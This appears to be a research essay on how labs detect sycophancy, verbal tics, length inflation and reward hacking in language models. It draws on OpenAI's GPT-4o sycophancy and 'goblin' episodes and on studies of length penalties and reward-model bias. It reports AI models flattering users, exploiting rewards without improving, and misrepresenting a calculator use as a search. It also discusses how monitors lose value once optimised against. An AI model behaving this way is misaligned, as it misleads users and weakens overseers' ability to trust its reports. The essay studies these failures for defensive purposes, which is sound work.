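OpenAI's launch process included no measure of sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one was in development. The A/B tests would have been a good place to try a simple one. Random assignment gives both models similar users and topics, so a difference in the rate of praise would have come from the update. But no published series shows how the praise rate, or a flip rate, changed before the release. The evidence shows only that OpenAI wasn't tracking a suitable statistic when it decided to launch.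 In controlled studies, different measures of sycophancy often moved in opposite directions, so even a sensibly chosen measure might have missed the problem.

The choice of baseline could also have hidden the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, including that one. Since March, company leaders had been receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. If each update is compared only with the one before it, three increases of 25% will nearly double a rate without crossing a 30% threshold. Comparing each update with a fixed older version avoids this.

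### Sycophancy scores since then

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy score, where lower is better. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 (64% lower) and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

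The agreement between the two measurements is encouraging because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, and a model's improvement on a score it was trained on is weak evidence by itself. But the comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what the April version would have scored or whether an alarm would have caught that version.

By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had also added tests to its standard checks for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania, according to its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance but give no sycophancy score, so readers can't compare that model with GPT-4o or GPT-5 on sycophancy.

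That card does contain a short series on response length, from HealthBench Professional, which tests how useful models are to clinicians. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Score after the length adjustment |
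|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,973 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,872 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2,285 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 2,775 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.3 gave the shortest answers and had the lowest score. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, answer length rose by 21% and the adjusted score rose by 5.5 points, so a warning based on growing length would have been a false alarm on this test.

### The goblins

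The best public record of a word count rising across releases is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked OpenAI to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

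The complaints came before the count, and "goblin" was on the list only because someone had happened to notice it. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, users and employees noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. An optional personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

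OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words. Shapira and colleagues used this kind of reward gap to forecast drift, but OpenAI measured it only after the habit had spread.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without it. The drift formula treats each prompt separately, so it would predict no change without the Nerdy prompt. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in others. Goblins also appeared in model-written text that OpenAI used as training examples for GPT-5.5, which would reinforce the habit.

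In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed the goblins. The company added an instruction to suppress them.

The November count came before GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a search for the cause of the increase might have found the faulty reward sooner. But the size of the increase didn't indicate whether it would continue. It's also debatable whether the outputs had become worse, since OpenAI acknowledges that some people found the goblins charming. The episode clearly shows that a reward shifted a word count, but it is much weaker evidence of a decline in quality.

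### How many responses a rare word needs

Suppose "goblin" initially appears in 1 response in 10,000, a rate assumed here for illustration. A 175% rise brings it to 2.75 in 10,000. With n responses from each period, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√((p₁ + p₂) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For the difference to equal 3 standard errors,

n = 9 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 9 × 0.000375 / 0.000175² ≈ 110,000

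At that size, the first sample would contain about 11 responses with goblins and the second about 30. The observed difference would still fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To detect the rise nine times in ten, the team would need about 225,000 responses per period.

The 52% rise in "gremlin" is much harder to detect, and would take about 840,000 responses per period to reach 3 standard errors if the starting rate were the same. Checking 500 prompts during training would be far too few to detect either increase, because the expected number of responses containing "goblin" would rise only from 0.05 to 0.14.

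A large company can easily find enough production traffic, but only after the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o, so 110,000 responses would be fewer than one for every 4,500 users.

Testing only the affected personality requires a much smaller sample. If the Nerdy personality had the same share of mentions at the start, its rate would be about 27 in 10,000, and detecting the same proportional rise at 3 standard errors would take only about 4,100 Nerdy responses per period. A team could generate that many before a release, but it would first have to suspect the personality or test every setting separately.

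Not knowing which word to count has a smaller effect on the required sample size. The search through 10,000 phrases described earlier needed a threshold of about 4.4 standard errors, which roughly doubles the sample to 240,000. However, such a search would also flag any word that had become more common for a legitimate reason. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples for other creatures, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

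An outside test illustrates the problem with small samples. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking five GPT models a few questions, ten times each. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 100 replies, and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" 8 times out of 10, and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took these results as evidence that the habit didn't come from training, but OpenAI's investigation contradicts this.

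### What else changes a production count

A behavioral count taken from production depends on the system prompt as well as the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery without retraining it. An instruction in Codex was similarly meant to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins, and users could remove it with a short command.

Product changes can also shift these statistics. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins to the retirement of the Nerdy personality. On the figures above, if the responses that would have used that personality had then mentioned goblins at the same rate as the rest, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds with no change to the model's parameters. A team that saw only the total might have concluded that the model was losing the habit.

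Changes in what users ask can also shift these statistics. A popular fantasy game or Halloween would lead to more mentions of goblins, and the start of a school term would bring more homework questions. Errors in the software that runs the model are another possible cause. A wrong randomness setting could increase repetition, and an error that cuts responses short would lower their mean length.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to compare an old and a new model on the same conversations. The method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement, so a difference between the models' responses can't come from a change in users.

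*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates how much the other factors matter. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, then measured the actual rates after its release. Their least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2, about twenty times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the tools behaved, so a count can change greatly even when the model stays the same.

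If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, which the researchers attribute to changes in the conversations. The 175% rise in "goblin" is a 2.75-fold increase, and the 52% rise in "gremlin" is about 1.5-fold. The comparison is loose because goblins are not among the 20 behaviors, but a change in users could plausibly have produced the whole rise in "gremlin".

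Replaying conversations works best for large changes. When the rate of a prohibited kind of content changed at least 1.5-fold, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviors, though, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change. The method can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

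A large model graded these behaviors, so the forecasts took more compute than simple counts would. But once the replayed responses exist, counting words, refusals or praise in them takes almost no compute. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could have used such counts to compare the update with older versions before any user saw it.

### Failures that never become cases

OpenAI has not released a version of the GPT-4o update without the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed to the update's sycophancy is uncertain. An A/B test compares two complete updates and can't isolate the effect of each change within them. The goblin investigation came closer to identifying a cause because OpenAI could directly compare the rewards given to similar outputs.

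These episodes also became public because somebody complained. If a model's wrong answers become more convincing, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, users may never complain and the company may never investigate. Such failures are missing from the record, so nobody can calculate how often a statistic would miss one. False alarms are missing too, because companies have little reason to report that a word became more common but turned out not to matter.

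The forecasts for GPT-5.4 avoid part of this selection. Williams and colleagues chose the 20 behaviors and fixed their predictions before looking at the production measurements, then reported both misses and successes. A company could do the same for length, refusals and praise by setting the alarm thresholds before each release and publishing every alarm, including false alarms.

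## What happens when the statistic is itself optimized

A team that trusts a statistic as a warning will want to correct the behavior that triggers it. The standard fixes in *What Broke & Why* include a repetition penalty against loops and a hard length cap as a backstop against padding. These measures may well improve the model, but they also make a normal reading of the statistic less reassuring.

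### Four degrees of pressure

A team can use a statistic in four ways, listed here from the least pressure to the most:

| What the team does | Effect on training | What a normal reading is worth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches the statistic | None | As much as before |
| Chooses checkpoints by it | None, but the team keeps policies that look normal on it | Somewhat less |
| Removes it from the reward model or its data | Weakens the incentive to change it, or reverses it | Much less, because the correction alone could explain the reading |
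| Penalizes it in the reward | Directly opposes the change | Least, because the penalty can hold it still while quality falls |

In November 2025 OpenAI counted mentions of goblins but did not act on the result, so the later rise in mentions still reflected what training was rewarding. After OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, a low count was weaker evidence that its rewards had stopped encouraging verbal tics.

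Choosing checkpoints by the statistic has a smaller effect, part of which is luck. If 20 checkpoints all refuse 4% of harmless prompts and a team tests each on 500 prompts, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 2.4%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this error. Over many runs, however, a team that drops every training recipe whose answers grow by more than 30% will be left with recipes whose failures don't involve length.

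When a statistic is part of the reward, it can reach its target without the model improving at the task. *What Broke & Why* describes a formatting reward that rises to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, because the model has learned the format but not the content.

### A flat statistic and a growing flaw

The drift formula shows why a penalty is so damaging to an alarm. Let f be the statistic for one response, such as its length, and r the proxy reward. If training maximizes r − λf, the mean of f changes at the rate

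Cov(f, r − λf) = Cov(f, r) − λVar(f)

which is zero when λ = Cov(f, r) / Var(f). A second feature m changes at the rate

Cov(m, r) − λCov(m, f)

If m is independent of f, the last term is zero and the penalty has no effect on m. The team sees a flat statistic while the other flaw keeps growing.

To see what this does to quality, add list formatting, M, to the earlier worked example. Under the starting model M is a standard normal, independent of substance s and length L. The reward model and true quality both treat it exactly as they treat length:

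proxy = s + L + M

gold = s + 0.5L − 0.25L² + 0.5M − 0.25M²

With λ = 1 on length, training maximizes s + M. Both of these features then have mean b, length stays at zero, and the KL distance is b², so d equals b again:

gold gain = d + 0.5d − 0.25d² = 1.5d − 0.25d²

This is the same curve as in the original example, with its peak at d = 3. In that example, mean length had risen by 3 standard deviations at the peak, but here it hasn't changed, so a length alarm would fire only by chance.

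Without the penalty, all three features have mean b, the KL distance is 1.5b², and the gold gain is 2b − 0.5b². The two runs compare as follows:

| d | Length, no penalty | Formatting, no penalty | Gold gain, no penalty | Length, penalty | Formatting, penalty | Gold gain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.90 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 | −2.20 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

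The penalty is worth having because it raises the best achievable gain from 2 to 2.25 and moves the peak from d = 2.45 to d = 3. The gain is slightly lower at d = 1, where a little extra length would have improved the answers. The penalty also increases formatting by 22% at any given KL distance, since none of the movement goes into length.

If length and formatting have correlation ρ in the example, the penalty that keeps length flat multiplies the drift in formatting by 1 − ρ. Lists usually make answers longer, so ρ is probably positive, and at ρ = 0.5 the penalty would halve the growth in formatting. Dense jargon can make answers shorter, so its correlation with length may be negative. At ρ = −0.5, the same kind of penalty would make jargon grow 50% faster. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the general problem that correcting one bias redirects optimization toward others the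 reward model also relies on.

### Penalizing length in DPO

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) subtracted a multiple of length from the reward and derived the matching DPO loss. Compared with ordinary DPO, this loss gives less weight to comparisons in which the preferred response is longer and more weight to those in which it is shorter. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

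In the dialogue data, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7, but ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the starting model's answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate was highest at that point, and afterwards only length and KL distance kept rising. With the penalty, length barely changed and the win rate improved steadily over two passes. The final policy had a higher win rate than the one from ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL distance. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor longer answers, so its bias doesn't explain this result.

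The penalty also made length an unreliable measure of the amount of optimization. Some penalized runs with a loose KL constraint had the same average length as ordinary runs with a tight one, although they had moved much further from the starting model. The extra movement raised win rates in these runs, but average length could have stayed the same even if win rates had fallen.

Rafailov and colleagues found a decline of that kind when they applied the same penalty to summarization under a range of KL constraints. Win rates rose and then fell both with and without the penalty. The penalized models did better after an adjustment for length, but worse than ordinary ones at small KL distances, as in the worked example at d = 1. The researchers think the penalty might have made over-optimization worse. They don't plot length beside these win rates, but Park and colleagues had found that penalized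 summaries stayed close to the starting model's length, so a length alarm would probably have missed the decline.

The two studies are compatible. The steady improvement came from one dialogue run, and Park and colleagues warn that the penalty may not prevent exploitation unrelated to verbosity.

They also show that a team can miss leftover length bias if it checks only the preference data and not the policy's own answers, which are the ones that matter for drift. The reward implied by each policy had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length accounted for 30–46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers. Part of that is automatic, because the implied reward is a sum over tokens and each token of a policy's own answer adds a positive amount on average.

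### Removing length from the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) removes length from the reward before reinforcement learning begins. Its reward model has two outputs, whose sum has to predict which response people prefer. An extra loss term trains one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output.

This output's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But the correlation covers responses to different prompts, while drift depends on responses to the same prompt. The study's accuracy figures allow a rough check of those, since people preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs:

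| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Share of pairs in which the model picked the longer response (calculated) | 78% | 73% |

ODIN's reward model had a near-zero correlation between reward and length, but it still picked the longer response more often than people did. When people preferred the shorter response, the model was wrong more than half the time. A team that looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the length bias was gone.

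The policies did improve, however. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models and compared them at equal length, so that a preference for long answers couldn't determine the result. GPT-4 rated ODIN's policies higher. At all three lengths tested, eight college students also preferred them to policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

The strength of such a penalty, λ, is hard to choose. The researchers point out that the covariance between reward and length can change constantly during training. So a λ that keeps length flat at first may be too weak or too strong later.

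Correcting a bias can also overshoot. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned critic's score as the reward. The critic favored short answers, and the researchers corrected for this at four strengths. From the weakest correction to the strongest, answer length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. They interpret the changes in both directions as exploitation of the reward. After a correction, a change in length can still reveal a fault, possibly in the correction itself, but an unchanged length is much less informative.

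The evidence on quality is mixed. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.53. Training policies on corrected versions of the reward model did not harm the policies' reasoning or knowledge, and sometimes improved them. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

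Singhal and colleagues found no countermeasure that worked in every setting. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length and using two outputs each lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favor the longer response. *One Bias After Another* therefore aims only to keep length from affecting the reward when two answers are equally correct.

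### The features nobody listed

Most such corrections need a formula for each feature they remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A team could also use these counts as warning statistics, so it has one fewer to watch for each feature it corrects. The reward model keeps its bias toward any feature that isn't on the list.

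In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor those features. For each feature, they made 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether the feature was present. An unbiased reward model would choose each version about half the time. They tested FsfairX, a public reward model, and OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned to correct several biases, but not biases about format.

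| Feature | FsfairX chose the response with it | OffsetBias chose the response with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emojis | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The rise for lists is nearly 4 standard errors. Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of these shifts, so they don't prove that the bias moved from one feature to another. But a policy trained on the corrected model would probably use more lists, and a team that watched only the biases it had corrected would miss this.

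Deleting the affected data isn't reliable either. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison that contained bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the response with a list 51% of the time. When they added biased comparisons amounting to 0.14% of the data, this rose to 71.5%. Even without them, DPO based on the reward model's scores made the policy use more bold text and lists. With a deliberately biased reward model, methods that keep collecting new responses from the policy, including PPO, amplified the bias more than DPO on a fixed set of responses.

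Correcting a named feature worked much better. Giving the reward model two outputs, as in ODIN, reduced its preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected model, so it's unknown which features a policy would have exploited next.

### Correcting the judge

A team that chooses models by their scores from an AI judge also selects for whatever the judge favors. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when asked for concise answers and 64.3% when asked for detailed ones.

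Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted the judge's choices with a regression:

log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction difficulty

and then set the length term to zero. The same requests for concise or detailed answers now moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this improvement is real falls short of the usual standard (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been benefiting from the judge's taste for length.

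The researchers note that a feature such as length may predict preferences at first but become less predictive once developers optimize for the metric. The corrected score also has weaknesses. Manipulating the lengths of GPT-4's answers raised its corrected win rate from 3.7% to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the length requested from a model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate may be inaccurate for a model whose answers are nearly all long, because the regression has few short answers for comparison.

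None of this protects against flaws unrelated to length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% with a single fixed response that ignored the instructions. Ordinary training is unlikely to reproduce this deliberate attack, but the result shows that correcting for length guarantees little about quality.

### A correction that kept the gains

The most favorable evidence comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

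new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers all the policy's responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

Multiplying the reward by a length penalty avoids a problem with subtracting one. The researchers' training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt and rescales the differences between their rewards. If every response fails and earns zero, subtracting a length penalty makes length the only source of difference, and rescaling gives that difference full weight however small the penalty is. The policy can then learn to write short responses instead of learning the task. With multiplication, all of those rewards stay at zero. In the researchers' tests, subtracting a penalty reduced the task reward at every penalty strength they tried.

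They trained two chat models against a learned reward model, with and without GR³:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary reward | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary reward | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
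| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard, ordinary training doubled the length of the larger model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ held them at 1,178 and still raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require the extra length. For the smaller model, the two benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether ordinary training helped, but GR³ raised both scores. AI judges produced all of these scores, and Arena-Hard scores did not reflect much of the damage in the CHERRL experiments. Still, GR³ did at least as well as ordinary training in all four comparisons with about half the tokens, which is good evidence that it removed padding without losing quality.

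A team with these results would be right to use the correction, but it could no longer use length as an alarm. The larger model's answers on Arena-Hard were only 0.6% longer after training than before, and their length might have changed just as little if another flaw had lowered the model's quality. In Li and colleagues' training curves for chat, average length under GR³ rose and then fell back. A sensitive alarm could therefore have gone off midway through a run that ended well, while a comparison of the first and last checkpoints would have shown almost no change.

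### Keeping some warnings useful

The same caution applies to more elaborate detectors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts its performance once it is used as a training signal. If the detector raises no flags after that, this is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

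One remedy is to keep a few statistics out of every decision, much as researchers hold back test data. A team might penalize length and repetition but leave list formatting and hedging alone. The closest thing to a test of this is a comparison of two reward models, FsfairX and OffsetBias, in which features that the correction hadn't targeted revealed changes that the targeted features could not. But the comparison didn't involve training a policy or measuring when a warning would appear.

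A reserved statistic works best if it has little correlation with the penalized ones. In the worked example with ρ = 0.9, the penalty on length would also remove 90% of the drift in formatting, so formatting would be a poor choice for the reserved statistic. A team can estimate these correlations from the starting model's responses, although they may change during training.

The rule also can't be absolute, since a warning that never affects a decision is useless. A reasonable compromise is to let a reserved statistic trigger only a closer reading of the outputs, and let the people reading them decide whether to stop. This still puts some optimization pressure on the statistic, but much less than an automatic stopping rule would.

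A team could rotate its reserved statistics, changing which ones it reserves from one run to the next. This should make it harder for a series of recipes to adapt to the same blind spot. It needn't interrupt the records, because a team that saves its outputs can calculate any count later. But the protection is limited. If the team reserves two of ten statistics at random, a flaw that shows up in only one of the ten has a 20% chance of showing up in a reserved one. None of the studies here tests rotation.

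Researchers have tested fresh human ratings mainly for comparing finished models. *ODIN* used 60 prompts per comparison, so each win rate had a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points and its panel could detect only large differences. Its method of matching answers by length is useful because raters may otherwise reward length, the feature the team is trying to control. Dubois and colleagues also checked their correction against people's votes, but on a ranking of models rather than on checkpoints from one run.

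ODIN also mentions continuing to collect human comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them, but warns that this is costly and depends on careful raters.

A direct test of reserved statistics would penalize length in several training runs, but not list formatting or hedging, and have people rate length-matched answers at every checkpoint. It would show whether either reserved statistic changes before the ratings fall, and how often it changes when the ratings don't fall. None of these studies includes such a test.
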